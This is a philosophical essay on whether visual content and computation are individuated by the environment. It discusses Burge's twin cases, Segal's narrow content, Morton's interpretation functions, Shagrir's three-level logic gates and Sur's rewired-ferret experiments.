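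This version has the advantage of needing no unusual optics. But the surroundings that distinguish the visex from the audex include the rest of the creature's body, so the two creatures are not duplicates. The example may show that what a component represents does not supervene on that component, but individualism is about whole individuals. Egan uses the same example to argue that the components are computationally identical.

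### Whether there could be such twins

Burge's appeal to success requires duplicates who stay physically alike while both getting on well in different environments. Two duplicates' eyes can easily receive the same light for a moment. For example, a woman might look with one eye at a mug while her duplicate looks at a mug twice as large and twice as far away. But if they both reach out, the duplicate's hand misses her mug, and from then on their sensations differ. For the women to stay alike and both succeed, the same movements have to work in both environments.

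Burge's example of cracks and shadows avoids this problem because Sebastian never does anything that would reveal the difference. But this weakens the appeal to success, because if neither man's actions ever depend on whether he is looking at a crack or a shadow, there is very little success for the difference in content to explain.

The twins' ancestry can matter too, because Burge thinks content can depend on causal relations in the evolution of the visual system as well as in a person's own learning. If the relevant difference lies in evolution, the twins' ancestors must have lived in different conditions and still evolved exactly the same visual system. Changing the laws of optics may not help. Farkas points out that our bodies also depend on the laws of nature, so if those laws are very different, it may make no sense to call the two people duplicates.

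The philosopher M. J. Cain argued in 2000 that nobody can construct a convincing twin case for creatures like us, because of facts about our internal workings. Cain thought the failure of the twin cases left open whether visual content is narrow, and that answering the question required an independent theory of visual content. Cain developed such a theory, based on the causal powers of visual states, and used it to reject individualism.

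A defender of Burge can reply that a twin case only has to be possible. Supervenience rules out even one pair of duplicates that differ in content, however far-fetched, and Burge requires only that their physical histories are the same up to a certain time. The reply is correct about supervenience, but being able to describe a case doesn't guarantee that it is possible. A case involving much simpler creatures might be easier to construct. It would show that some visual content is wide, but not that human visual content is, and Marr's theory is about human vision.

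### Burge's later view

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an argument in Burge's book *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) has replaced the twin case as his main ground for thinking that perception depends on the environment in this way. He now holds that perceptual states that represent the environment must depend partly on causal relations between individuals and their environment. He thinks we can know this a priori, meaning that our justification doesn't rely on observation, although we need observation to find out that there are any perceptual states.

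Burge calls this dependence constitutive, meaning, as he explained in the interview, that a mental state depends on something to be the kind of state it is. This is a stronger claim than that the environment causes perceptual states, which nobody denies. The relevant relations to the environment can lie in the perceiver's past or her ancestors' past. Burge does not mean that a state's content depends on whatever is in front of her at the time, so she can still be wrong about what she is looking at.

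The teaching handout *Tyler Burge's Main Claims* (2011) quotes several of Burge's formulations, which differ in strength. In 2007 he wrote that many mental states are what they are partly because of their relations to a wider reality. In 2010 he added that such relations help to determine the specific natures of those states. Someone could accept the first claim without the second. Perhaps nothing can perceive unless it or its ancestors have interacted with some environment or other. Even so, the details of that environment might not settle whether a state represents a crack or a shadow, and Burge's verdict on Sebastian requires that they do.

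Burge also added conditions on what a perceptual state can represent. He thinks perceptual states are likely to represent the kinds of things in an animal's surroundings that biologists refer to when they explain how it eats, mates and navigates. Biologists refer to these things even when the animal does not represent anything. This condition tends to rule out patterns of stimulation at the sense organs and properties made up by philosophers, such as being a collection of undetached rabbit parts. The perceiver must also be able to discriminate what the state represents. This ability has to involve perceptual constancies, such as seeing a plate as round from different angles even though its image on the retina changes shape.

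These conditions help with Farkas's objection, because someone who can't discriminate old cracks from new ones doesn't perceive them as old. But Sebastian can't discriminate shadows from cracks either. According to the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Burge's general answer to this kind of worry is that people can think about a kind of thing without knowing everything about it or being able to tell it from every look-alike. That is plausible for water and XYZ, which are on different planets, but less so for Sebastian, who comes across both cracks and shadows and treats them alike. The later view therefore needs an account of how much discrimination is enough.

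Burge still defends the claim that perception represents distal things. He wrote Burge and Burge (2022) with his son Johannes, a vision scientist, in response to experiments in which Jorge Morales and colleagues asked people to distinguish circular objects from elliptical ones quickly. People found this harder when the circular object was at an angle, so that its image on the retina was also an ellipse. Morales and colleagues took this as evidence that people see an elliptical shape even when they know the object is round. The Burges accept that the shape on the retina affects the perceptual state, but deny that people perceive it, and argue that scientists don't need a perspectival shape of this kind to explain perception. If they are right, vision scientists have good reason to attribute distal contents. That doesn't decide between Burge and Segal, because Segal's "crackdow" is a distal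 content too.

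## The argument that the environment only guides the theorist

Burge supported his argument by imagining vision scientists studying another species. He wrote that if the animals dealt successfully with a different set of visible properties, Marr's theory would attribute different representations to them, whether or not their physical mechanisms differed. Francescotti agrees that the scientists would have to study the animals' surroundings but denies that this would commit them to externalism.

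He thinks Burge confused the question of whether theorists appeal to a fact when they try to describe something with the question of whether they make the thing's type depend partly on that fact. A doctor diagnosing malaria, for example, appeals to the patient's travel history without making it part of what malaria is.

Francescotti first applies the distinction to a theory that is clearly not externalist, on which mental states are brain states. Its supporters would still notice that human vision is accurate in some conditions but not in others, such as in total darkness or when electrodes stimulate the visual cortex. They would want to know which conditions accurate vision needs, and their answer would be a list of constraints much like Marr's.

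### Psychologists and an unfamiliar species

The harder case for Francescotti is Marr's use of the environment to work out what a state represents, as when facts about outlines led him to generalized cones. Francescotti answers by imagining a team of psychologists who set out to study previously unstudied animals that seem to see well. Before they start, the psychologists believe that the animals' visual states have definite contents, whatever any theory says about them, and that the animals' brains completely determine those contents. But they think the best way to explain perception is to show how it helps an animal deal with its surroundings, so they adopt Marr's method.

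The psychologists begin by finding out what the animals can reliably detect. They test whether the animals can detect both horizontal and vertical edges, tell the edge of an object from the edge of its shadow, and pick out a figure from its background. If the animals are very bad at seeing depth, the psychologists will probably not credit them with representations of generalized cones. If the animals are much better than people at detecting changes in brightness, the psychologists will probably describe the early stages of the animals' vision as more complicated than ours, perhaps with more filters.

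The psychologists also have to study the conditions in which the animals succeed. Suppose the animals see depth only when an object is at a certain angle to their line of sight. That would affect the psychologists' account of how the animals' representations of depth develop from earlier ones, and the account might differ considerably from Marr's. Their finished theory would also mention the environment, because it would explain how the animals' visual states help them get information about their surroundings.

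This story seems coherent, though Francescotti expected Burge to deny that. The psychologists consult the environment at every step and never give up their belief that the brain fixes content. So a theory of vision can rely on facts about the environment, and even contain them, without implying that the environment fixes content.

The story does not show that the psychologists are right about the brain, because they held that belief before they saw any animals and none of their discoveries tested it. Skin doctors who thought that sunburn was merely a condition of the skin could also ask their patients about trips to the beach. They would make the usual diagnoses but be mistaken about what sunburn is.

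A second team might believe that content depends partly on what the animals and their ancestors have dealt with. They would run the same experiments and attribute the same contents. The teams would have reason to disagree only if they found a physically identical species living successfully among different things, and nobody ever has. Both readings predict that vision scientists will consult the environment, so the fact that they do is no evidence for either.

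The same is true in the laboratory. To find the neural activity that carries a content, experimenters look for signals that correlate with something they can measure, such as a feature of the stimulus. Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, calls these measured features determinants of content, but Francescotti's psychologists could run the same experiment and call them evidence of content.

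His psychologists do need to explain why their evidence is good evidence. A trip to the tropics is evidence of malaria because infected mosquitoes live there. If the brain alone fixes what an animal's states represent, the psychologists need a similar reason to expect those contents to match what the animal is good at detecting. Natural selection might provide one, since animals whose visual states were usually inaccurate would tend to die young. The second team has a shorter explanation, that what the animals detect helps to fix what their states represent. This gives the constitutive reading a small advantage but is far from proving it.

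Francescotti claims only that Marr's theory is neutral. He points out that other theories might still be committed to externalism.

### Could a visual system be wrong most of the time?

Francescotti considers an objection based on information. Nobody can know something false, and perhaps information is similar. An animal can sometimes be misinformed about horizontal edges, but if it usually gets them wrong, it is not processing information about them. Marr treats the human visual system as an information processor, so he assumes it is usually right. It seems to follow, much as in Burge's appeal to success, that if a man's duplicate lives in a world where the man's visual states would nearly always be false, the duplicate's states must represent something different.

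Francescotti replies that Marr was describing how human vision ordinarily works. His method assumes that the typical human is mostly right, so an unlucky man who lives somewhere that doesn't suit his eyes could still misperceive things most of the time. Marr's approach would even help explain what had gone wrong, by comparing him with people whose vision works normally.

Francescotti's reply deals with one misplaced man, but the typical human it relies on belongs to a population that lives in a particular environment. A whole population of our duplicates could have always lived in the other world, and each of them would be typical there. If the typical member of a population has to be mostly right, the duplicates' visual states must differ in content from ours because their surroundings differ. The reply therefore makes content independent of where an individual happens to be, but dependent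 on where the individual's kind lives. Burge could accept that, because he allows the relations that fix content to lie in the history of a perceiver's ancestors.

An internalist could count both populations as one kind and ask what is typical of all of them together. But what people represented would then depend on how many of them lived in each world, which is also a fact outside the individual.

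A better reply is that Marr's assumption limits where his method works. Foresters who date trees by counting rings assume that a tree adds one ring a year. In a climate without seasons, the method may give the wrong answer, but nobody would conclude that this changes the trees' age. Similarly, if a population's visual states were mostly false, Marr's method would be the wrong one to use on them, but that would not mean the states represented something else.

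But Burge's duplicates are supposed to be doing well, and it is hard to believe that a whole population finds its way around using visual states that are nearly always false. An internalist therefore needs a content that both populations can share and that is usually true for both.

### Segal's shared content

Gabriel Segal proposed contents of this kind in "Seeing What Is Not There" (1989). On his view, the visual states of Sebastian and his duplicate both represent the same broader property, being a "crackdow", which cracks and shadows share, so both men are nearly always right. Egan notes that Segal is attacking Burge's premise that the normal causes of a visual state individuate its content.

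Segal and Burge disagree about when Sebastian makes a mistake. If he looks at a crack, Burge says he is wrong and Segal says he is right. Segal's view still leaves room for error, because if a speck floating inside Sebastian's eye put him into the same state when there was nothing on the wall, he and his duplicate would both be wrong.

Segal also had a principle for working out what a visual state represents. According to Egan, he held that the next stage of processing tightly limits what the state can represent, because a stage represents what the next stage uses. This principle supports the broader content in Sebastian's case. No later stage of his vision uses the difference between cracks and shadows, because if one did, he and his duplicate would not stay alike.

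Egan objects that Segal's contents would have to be "wildly disjunctive", meaning long lists joined by "or". A narrow content has to be the same for every possible duplicate. Cracks normally cause the state in one world, shadows in another, and perhaps ink marks, hairs or things nobody has imagined in others. The content would need an entry for each. She finds it hard to see how such a content could help explain what the visual system does next. A theorist could explain that just as well by referring to a feature of the retinal image, without saying that the state represents anything in the world.

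Segal can reply that "crackdow" is disjunctive only in our vocabulary. Farkas points out that the concept of a horse isn't disjunctive merely because every horse is a stallion, a mare or a gelding. We think of a crackdow as a shadow or a crack because we, unlike Sebastian, have those two words and care about the difference. Burge himself warned philosophers to be careful when using their own concepts to describe the thoughts of someone in an imaginary situation, and Farkas accuses him of forgetting that warning here.

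Segal also doesn't need the narrow content to cover every possible cause. All duplicates must share that content, but it doesn't have to be true for all of them. Suppose the content is that there is a thin dark mark on a surface. Cracks, shadows and ink marks all fit. In a world where magnetic fields normally caused the state, the duplicates would be wrong. This would be a problem for Segal only if those duplicates flourished anyway, and it is far from clear that they could.

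Egan's later work gives Segal some further help. In *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*, Egan (1999) calls his account of narrow content in computational theories of vision the most promising one, although she still thinks such theories don't need one. She also says that Marr's "edges" represent something disjunctive. They sometimes correlate with a change in the depth or slope of a surface, sometimes with a change in lighting, and sometimes with a change in how much light the surface reflects. So a content that covers very different physical things can be useful in a theory of vision, and this one seems to cover both cracks and shadows.

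Egan nevertheless counts the content as wide, because she thinks the correlations in the subject's normal environment determine which items belong on the list. On her view, changes in lighting would not be on the list in a world where they never produced visible edges. Segal would assign the same content in both worlds. They disagree about what determines which items are on the list, and Segal can use his principle about later stages to answer that question without referring to the environment.

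Egan's other complaint is that the processing can be explained without any content. This is harder to answer, but it applies to wide contents as well. The next stage of Sebastian's vision responds to the physical state it receives, and would do so whether that state represented a shadow, a crackdow or nothing. Egan accepts this. She thinks content instead connects the computations with the question a theory of vision is meant to answer, which is how people get information about their surroundings. "There is a thin dark mark on the wall" is information about someone's surroundings, so Segal's contents could provide that connection too, though less precisely than Burge's.

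*Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy* (Aydede 1997) discusses theories that propose something similar about thoughts, namely that Oscar and his twin on Twin Earth share the content "H2O or XYZ". This is harder to believe than Segal's proposal, because people who say "water" usually mean whatever the liquid in the lakes really is, and they will let a chemist correct them. An early stage of vision has no such intentions, so there is less reason to think it represents something more specific than it can detect.

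### Butler's route

Keith Butler agreed with Segal that Marr's theory gives us no reason to individuate visual states by anything outside the individual. But in *Individualism and Marr's Computational Theory of Vision* (1996), he said he reached this conclusion by a rather different route. Segal accepts that visual states are individuated by their content, and argues that this content is narrow. *Content, Computation and Externalism* lists Butler (1998) among those who think that computational theories individuate states by their syntactic properties, which are formal properties that don't depend on what a state represents. If they are right, Burge's premise that Marr's theory individuates some visual states by their contents is false, even if the states' contents are wide.

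The position sounds much like Egan's, but Butler objected to her version of it. On her account, the states that a computational theory of vision describes are not essentially visual, because the visex and its double in the auditory system, the audex, would be in the same states. Egan reports that Butler considered this consequence very nearly a refutation of her view, but she sees nothing wrong with it.

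Someone who shares Butler's worry needs to explain, without appealing to the outside world, what makes a state visual. The state's connections to the eyes might be enough. Those connections are outside the component but inside the person, so all of the person's duplicates have them. An individualist about people can therefore insist that visual states are essentially visual, as long as she doesn't also say that each component's states depend only on that component.

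### One theory or two

Peter Morton looked for a position between Burge and his critics. His starting point is the mathematical definition of computation. To say that a mechanism computes something, a theorist needs an interpretation function, a mapping from the mechanism's states to the things they are taken to represent. Call this mapping I. If the mechanism is in state c, let P(c) be the state that follows. Morton says that the mechanism computes a function F if, for every relevant state c,

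I(P(c)) = F(I(c))

We therefore get the same answer whether we run the mechanism and then interpret the result, or interpret the starting state and then apply the function.

In a made-up example, a mechanism goes from state p₁ to q₁ and from p₂ to q₂. In our world, the p-states occur in response to the disparity between the two eyes' images, which is a guide to distance. In another world, light travels along bent paths, and disparity is a guide to how steeply a surface slopes.

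| State of the mechanism | Interpretation in our world | Interpretation in the other world |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | small disparity | small disparity |
| p₂ | large disparity | large disparity |
| q₁ | far away | gentle slope |
| q₂ | nearby | steep slope |

Both interpretations satisfy the equation. In our world, for example, the mechanism turns p₁ into q₁. We interpret q₁ as "far away", which is also what the function gives for a small disparity. In the other world, the same physical change counts as working out that a slope is gentle.

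Morton thinks a theorist could have good reason to use a different interpretation in each world. The new interpretation must pick out something that depends on disparity there, and the mechanism must compute that dependence. The interpretation must also suit the rest of the visual system, because each stage passes its results to the next. Morton admits it is hard to imagine a concrete case that meets these conditions, and he doesn't find Burge's examples convincing. But he sees nothing impossible about such a case, so he accepts Burge's conclusion that physically identical systems in different environments can have different contents.

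He adds the restriction that, within a single theory, the same physical state must always have the same interpretation, so there can be no difference in content without a physical difference. Suppose a woman's visual system gets the shape of a wobbling jelly wrong. Without this restriction, a theorist could remove the mistake by declaring that, on this occasion, her state represents the jelly's real shape. If theorists could do that freely, they could describe any visual system as always right, and its success would no longer need explaining.

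Morton's reason for the restriction is that visual processes respond only to physical differences, not to what a representation is about or whether it is true. The environment can justify choosing one theory over another, but theorists can't then use it to explain why one state leads to the next. He thinks Fodor was right about this but wrong to conclude that psychologists have no use for facts about truth and reference.

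The restriction also answers one of Egan's arguments against Burge. She held that theorists must keep the same interpretation across environments to explain why a visual system fails outside its usual one. Morton agrees that they must be able to explain such failures, but he thinks they need only keep the interpretation fixed within a theory. The theory for our world can explain why someone from our world would misjudge distances in the world of bent light, and theorists can still use another theory for the people who have always lived there.

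This compromise favors Burge. Morton rejects individualism, and Burge can accept the restriction because he already allows for occasional misperception. *Content, Computation and Externalism* groups Morton with Segal as a defender of narrow content, but Morton writes that it is reasonable to regard Marr's theory as nonindividualistic.

Morton doesn't explain when one theory should give way to another. The visitor to the world of bent light misjudges distances on her first day. If she stays for forty years and raises her children there, at some point the local theory presumably applies to the family. A state that used to be a mistake about distance would then be a correct representation of slope. Without an account of when this happens, Morton's position doesn't settle which of their perceptions are mistakes.

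Morton's position also goes further than saying that the environment guides theorists. Francescotti's psychologists use the environment as evidence about contents the brain has already fixed. They could not use it as evidence that two identical brains have different contents, because they believe that is impossible. If Morton's two interpretations are both correct, each in its own world, then the environment has done more than help theorists find them.

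## Whether the environment settles which computation a system performs

Egan can accept Morton's case of one mechanism with two interpretations because she classifies visual states by the computations they take part in, not by what they represent. She also thinks those computations depend only on what is inside the system. Whether she is right depends on what determines which computation a physical system performs.

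### Two mappings

The simplest logic gate is an inverter, which outputs a high voltage when it receives a low one and a low voltage when it receives a high one. An engineer who describes it as a computing device ignores most of the physical detail and groups the voltages, so that anything below 5 volts counts as the symbol 0 and anything above counts as the symbol 1. Egan calls this kind of mapping, from groups of physical states to computational states, a realization function. The symbols don't yet have to stand for anything.

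A second mapping, the interpretation function, pairs the symbols with what they represent. To describe a device as an adder, a theorist has to pair its symbols with numbers, though she could pair the same symbols with colours for some other purpose. If 0 stands for "false" and 1 for "true", the inverter computes the logical function NOT.

Morton's condition for computing a function F, I(P(c)) = F(I(c)), combines the two mappings, because I maps physical states directly to the values they stand for. Suppose the inverter receives 2 volts. It outputs 8 volts, which stands for "true", so the left side of the equation is "true". The right side is also "true", because 2 volts stands for "false" and NOT turns "false" into "true". The two sides agree for every other voltage the gate can receive, so the gate computes NOT.

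### Why a stone can compute almost anything

A stone warming in the sun can meet this condition too. Suppose its temperature is 10 degrees at nine o'clock and rises by a degree an hour until noon. Let 10 and 12 degrees stand for "false", and 11 and 13 for "true". Every hour the stone goes from a state that stands for one truth value to one that stands for the other, so it computes NOT. If the four temperatures instead stand for red, green, amber and red, the stone runs through the sequence of a traffic light.

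The stone supplies only a series of different states, but anyone with enough states can get whatever answers she wants by choosing how to label them. Morton therefore observes that, without restrictions on the mappings, every physical system computes every function. *Content, Computation and Externalism* describes two well-known versions of the problem. In 1988 Putnam argued that every ordinary open system realizes every finite automaton, a simple kind of abstract machine. John Searle wrote in 1992 that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. If Searle was right, the visual system performs every computation, so there is no point in asking which one it performs.

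Philosophers such as David Chalmers respond by restricting the mappings. An acceptable mapping has to reflect the system's causal structure, which includes what the system would have done with other inputs. The inverter would have put out a low voltage if it had received a high one, but nobody can give the stone the input "true" at nine o'clock to test what it would do. Some philosophers also require a mapping to group physically similar states, which rules out grouping 10 degrees with 12 but not 11 just to produce the desired answer.

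### Duplicates and components

Egan argues that physical duplicates are computational duplicates. A realization function groups physical states, so if two systems are physically identical, any grouping that fits one fits the other. Any computational reason to ascribe a symbol to the first system is therefore equally a reason to ascribe it to the second. The interpretation function may change with the environment, but on her account it has no part in classifying the computational states.

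Egan also applies the argument to parts of people, using Davies's example of the visex and the audex, physically identical components of a visual system and an auditory one. Davies thought the two were in different computational states, because a theory of the visex is about components of visual systems and a theory of the audex is about components of auditory ones. Egan concludes that they are in the same computational states, because they are physically identical and so a single formal description covers both. Even the rest of the creature's brain therefore does not help determine which computational states the component is in. Nor would it matter to her if someone could also interpret the visex as calculating the New York Mets' batting averages, because the mechanism would still be a possible visual system.

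*Miscomputing Individualistically* calls the general position computational individualism, the view that neither a system's environment nor its role in a larger system affects its computational structure, as long as the laws of nature stay the same. The paper argues that individualists can explain miscomputation, which occurs when a system violates a norm about what it should compute, more easily than their opponents can. It acknowledges that most philosophers who write about the question reject individualism. Many do so because of examples like the following.

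### A gate with three voltage levels

Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* describes an electronic gate with two inputs and one output. The gate distinguishes three voltage levels: low (0–3 volts), middle (4–6 volts) and high (7–10 volts). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. An engineer who wants to use it as an ordinary logic gate, with only the symbols 0 and 1, has to decide how to treat the middle level.

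| Inputs, in either order | Output | Low and middle are 0, high is 1 | Low is 0, middle and high are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, middle | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, low | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| **Kind of gate** | | **AND** | **OR** |

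If someone groups the middle level with the low one, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, which makes the device an AND gate. If they group it with the high level, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, which makes it an OR gate, even though the device behaves the same way in both cases.

Unlike the interpretations of the stone, both groupings satisfy the usual restrictions. Each groups neighbouring voltages together and correctly predicts what the gate would do with any input. The gate also can't compute every function, since no way of sorting its three levels into two makes it an exclusive-or gate, whose output is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

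Shagrir describes a second three-level gate that is an exclusive-or gate under the first grouping and an OR gate under the second. When both gates receive the same two inputs, the pair adds them under the first grouping. The AND gate supplies the left digit of the answer and the exclusive-or gate the right digit, so inputs of 1 and 1 give 10, which is two in binary. Under the second grouping, both gates are OR gates, so inputs of 0 and 1 give 11, or three, and the pair is not adding. Shagrir argues that engineers could build much larger machines from such parts, and that for any automaton they could make a device that implements both it and a different automaton with the same number of gates.

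Egan is right that two identical gates have the same acceptable groupings. But if there are two acceptable groupings, one gate might compute AND while its duplicate computes OR. Egan therefore needs a further reason to think the same grouping must be correct for both.

### Why Shagrir thinks content selects the computation

Suppose two people do sums with adders, and only one of the adders has three-level gates, which let it also serve as a pair of OR gates. Shagrir thinks we would say that both devices perform the same computation. If the owner of the three-level device starts using it for a job that relies on the OR gates, the devices no longer perform the same computation. He concludes that we classify a device by the structure it uses for its current task and ignore any others it implements.

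The voltages are compatible with both AND and OR, and Shagrir argues that the content of the states determines which one the gate computes. If the low and middle levels both represent apples and the high level represents oranges, the gate computes AND. If the low level represents apples and the other two represent oranges, it computes OR. Only the pattern of sameness and difference matters, so replacing apples and oranges with red and green wouldn't change the computation. This puts him between Burge, who thinks the specific content helps to make a computational state what it is, and Egan, who thinks content never does.

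*Content, Computation and Externalism* uses the same idea to revise the example of the visex and the audex. Davies and Egan assumed that the two components have the same formal structure and differ only in what they represent. But certain cells in the visex might produce up to 5 millivolts for one kind of light and 5 to 10 for another, while the corresponding cells in the audex produce up to 2.5 millivolts for one kind of sound and 2.5 to 10 for another. (Real neurons would be more likely to use their rate of firing.) Groups of cells that work as AND gates in the visex could then work as OR gates in the audex, even though the two components are physically identical.

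Even if this is right, it doesn't follow that the outside world helps settle which computation someone's brain performs. The content that selects the grouping might be narrow, in which case duplicates would still share it. Shagrir says only that if content is wide, then computation depends on the environment too. The revised example, like Davies's original, also compares components rather than whole people.

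Shagrir also uses his argument to explain why Marr studied the task of vision before the machinery. According to Shagrir, the brain implements so many algorithms at once that someone who looked only at neurons could not tell which one was for seeing. Marr compared studying only neurons to trying to understand how birds fly by studying only feathers. Shagrir thinks Marr's advice to study the task first works because content determines which algorithm is the right one, whereas most people take it to be advice about how to make discoveries.

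But the advice would be just as good if facts inside the brain settled the answer. Suppose the next stage of vision responds to middle voltages exactly as it does to low ones. Anyone who could trace all the connections would see that the first grouping was the relevant one. A theorist who couldn't trace them might reach the same answer by thinking about the task, but the task would then only be evidence for that answer.

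### Keeping all three levels

Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, argues that no one has to choose between AND and OR, because a table of what the gate does with each combination of voltages fully specifies its computation. A theorist can describe the gate as an AND gate or an OR gate only by ignoring one of the distinctions it makes. She may have a good reason to do so, but Dewhurst thinks her choice doesn't affect which computation the gate performs.

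This account is mechanistic, meaning that it identifies a computation by a system's physical parts and how they interact. The parts are processors, such as gates, and the units they work on, which Dewhurst calls digits. On this account, two identical gates perform the same computation whatever they are connected to. Dewhurst agrees with Shagrir that nothing inside the gate makes it an AND gate, and he accepts that the environment may help to fix what mental states represent, but he places both matters outside computation. One advantage is that philosophers can use computation to explain content without arguing in a circle, as they would if content helped to settle the computation.

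The drawback is that very few devices would perform the same computation. A two-level adder and a three-level adder would not, even if they gave the same answer to every sum. Dewhurst accepts this and says that the two adders share an algorithm but not a computation. He is less sure what to say about the fact that no two physical devices are exactly alike. He suggests either letting experts decide which differences matter, as they do when they compare people's hearts and arteries, or accepting that no two devices ever perform the same computation.

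Dimitri Coelho Mollo avoids part of this problem by replacing the voltages with labels. If the three levels are just A, B and C, a gate that works by water pressure can perform the same computation as an electronic one. He still counts two-level and three-level gates as performing different computations, and he thinks this is right because the three-level gate can do more.

Shagrir replies with the example of a factory whose sensors all work by computing the same function. If the makers discovered that some of the sensors had an extra voltage level that played no part in the sensing, they would not decide that those sensors had been performing a different computation. If such an extra level did change the computation, a theory of how people see depth would have to treat Mary and Paul as different kinds of computer just because one cell in Mary's visual system had a third level and the corresponding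 cell in Paul's did not.

This seems a strong objection if "computation" means whatever vision scientists describe when they generalize about people. Dewhurst could answer that the scientists are describing algorithms, but then the dispute is partly about the word. Both he and Shagrir hold that the gate's physical structure settles the three-level table but not the choice between AND and OR. They disagree about whether to call the table or the logical function the computation.

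### Selecting a grouping without content

Another reply is to accept that something outside the gate selects the grouping but deny that it has to be content. Piccinini (2008) argues in *Computation without Representation* that functional properties individuate computational states, and that a mechanistic explanation can specify these properties without mentioning representation. According to Dewhurst, Piccinini grants that Shagrir's device implements several computations and holds that the context determines which one is explanatory.

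Suppose the three-level gate is connected to a motor. If the motor turns only when it receives more than 6.5 volts, middle and low outputs have the same effect, and the gate works as an AND gate as long as the devices supplying its inputs also divide voltages at that point. If the motor turns above 3.5 volts, and the inputs are divided there too, the gate works as an OR gate. We can tell which computation the gate performs in each case without deciding whether the voltages represent anything.

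Piccinini did not think that this context extended very far. Harbecke and Shagrir (2019), in *The Role of the Environment in Computational Explanations*, quote his remark that in a nervous system it "only reaches sensory receptors and muscle fibers". On this view, what a component computes can depend on the rest of the body, but nothing outside the body determines what the whole person computes. Physical duplicates have the same receptors and muscles, so they would perform the same computations. Piccinini thus rejected Egan's claim about components but accepted her claim about people.

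In *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, Shagrir describes a gate whose output is high when at least one of its inputs is high, and imagines connecting it to two sensors and a robot's arm in two ways. In the first, pressing a sensor sends the gate a high voltage, and the arm moves if either sensor is pressed. In the second, pressing a sensor sends a low voltage, and the arm moves only if both are pressed. Shagrir thinks that OR explains the movement in the first case and AND in the second, and that the difference lies in what the voltages represent. In *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan gives her own causal explanation of the difference. She says that the gate responds to voltages in the same way in both cases, but the sensors send it different voltages. Once we know this, she says, we don't need content to settle anything further.

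Egan is right that the wiring explains how the arm moves, but the wiring is outside the gate. If the gate computes OR with one set of connections and AND with another, its surroundings help settle what it computes, and her earlier claim that they are irrelevant is false. She could avoid this conclusion by identifying the computation with the gate's response to voltages, as Dewhurst does. But Shagrir warns that the logical function would then be no more a part of the theory than any other content is, and Egan has always held that a computational theory specifies the mathematical function a system computes.

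Harbecke and Shagrir argue that a system's receptors and muscles do not always settle which computation it performs. Their example is a man who directs aircraft on the ground and hears beeps from the control tower through his earphones. He raises one arm when he hears a beep in one ear, and both arms when he hears a beep in both, which tells the pilot to park facing him. If only two raised arms count as a signal, he works as an AND gate, but if one arm is enough, he works as an OR gate. The beeps and muscle movements are the same either way, so which gate he is must depend on something further out in the environment, such as the code he shares with pilots. They add that we don't need to know how the beeps reach him to explain what he computes, since many different devices could have delivered the same information.

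The example would be more convincing if the man did not know the code. If he understands that two raised arms are a signal and one is not, that knowledge is in his brain, and a colleague trained in a different code would not be his duplicate. A twin case requires a man who raises his arms when he hears beeps and has no idea what the gesture means to anyone. It is then less obvious that the pilots' code affects what he is computing, since it may affect only how they use the computation.

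Some mechanists nevertheless agree that facts about the environment can select the computation, as Shagrir notes in his comments on Egan. One way to develop this idea is to appeal to evolution. A snail might have a moisture sensor on each side, both connected to a three-level gate. It stays in its shell when both sides are dry, comes all the way out when both are soaked, and otherwise comes halfway out. If its ancestors survived because coming all the way out allowed them to feed, and coming halfway out made no difference, the gate would have the biological function of computing AND. If they survived because they came out at least halfway, its function would be to compute OR. Two physically identical snails could therefore perform different computations because their ancestors had lived in different places. If both benefits mattered, the snail's history might not select either function.

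This position gives the environment a larger role than any other mechanistic account does, without appealing to content. Someone can therefore reject computational individualism without agreeing with Burge that content helps to individuate computational states.

### The rewired ferrets

In experiments first published in 1988, Mriganka Sur and colleagues did something that looks similar to exchanging a visex for an audex, which no surgeon has done. They operated on newborn ferrets, whose brains are still very immature. They destroyed some of the places where nerve fibres from the eye normally end, and cut the fibres that carry signals about sound to the auditory thalamus, which relays them to the auditory cortex. Some of the fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus. When the ferrets were adults, cells in their auditory cortex responded to light.

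In 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur reported that ferrets could use this pathway to see. They had rewired only one hemisphere in each ferret. They trained the ferrets to go to one spout for a reward after a light and to another after a sound, using lights in the half of the visual field that the normal hemisphere processes. Then they showed lights in the other half. If the signals reaching the auditory cortex had seemed like sounds to the ferrets, the ferrets should have gone to the sound spout, but they generally went to the light spout.

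The rewired hemisphere still had some of its normal visual pathway, so the researchers destroyed the visual part of the thalamus on that side. The ferrets continued to respond to the lights as lights. When the researchers also destroyed the auditory cortex on that side, the ferrets largely lost this ability. In other tests, ferrets could use the rewired pathway to distinguish patterns of wide and narrow stripes, though they saw less detail than with the normal one.

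The rewired cortex differed from normal auditory cortex, so this is not a real twin case, in which the same piece of cortex would represent sounds in one animal and lights in another. Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Sur, also in 2000, found that many cells in rewired auditory cortex responded best to lines at a particular angle, and that their tuning was about as sharp as that of cells in normal visual cortex. Cells that preferred similar angles were grouped together, although the map was less orderly than in visual cortex. The long-range connections between cells had also changed, and formed a pattern between those of normal auditory and normal visual cortex.

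The new input had therefore physically altered the cortex. Egan and Dewhurst would expect a region with different connections to perform different computations, and an internalist about content would expect it to represent different things. Burge would also expect it to represent different things, namely visible ones, because its activity now normally depends on them. The experiments show that input can strongly influence how a brain region develops, which nobody in the dispute denies.

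The change the researchers made was also inside the animals. The rewired ferrets lived in the same sort of world as other ferrets but differed in which organ was connected to which part of the brain. Even if the cortex had stayed exactly the same, the experiment, like Davies's example, would have tested what components represent or compute, not whether two identical animals could differ. A real version of Davies's example would need a piece of cortex that received a new kind of input without changing, but a young ferret's cortex changes in response to its input.

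## Whether content belongs to the theory or to its presentation

Egan thinks vision scientists need facts about the environment to work out what problems a visual system has to solve. She adds that they should reject any proposed mechanism that is evolutionarily implausible. But she denies that facts about the environment help to classify the states a computational theory describes.

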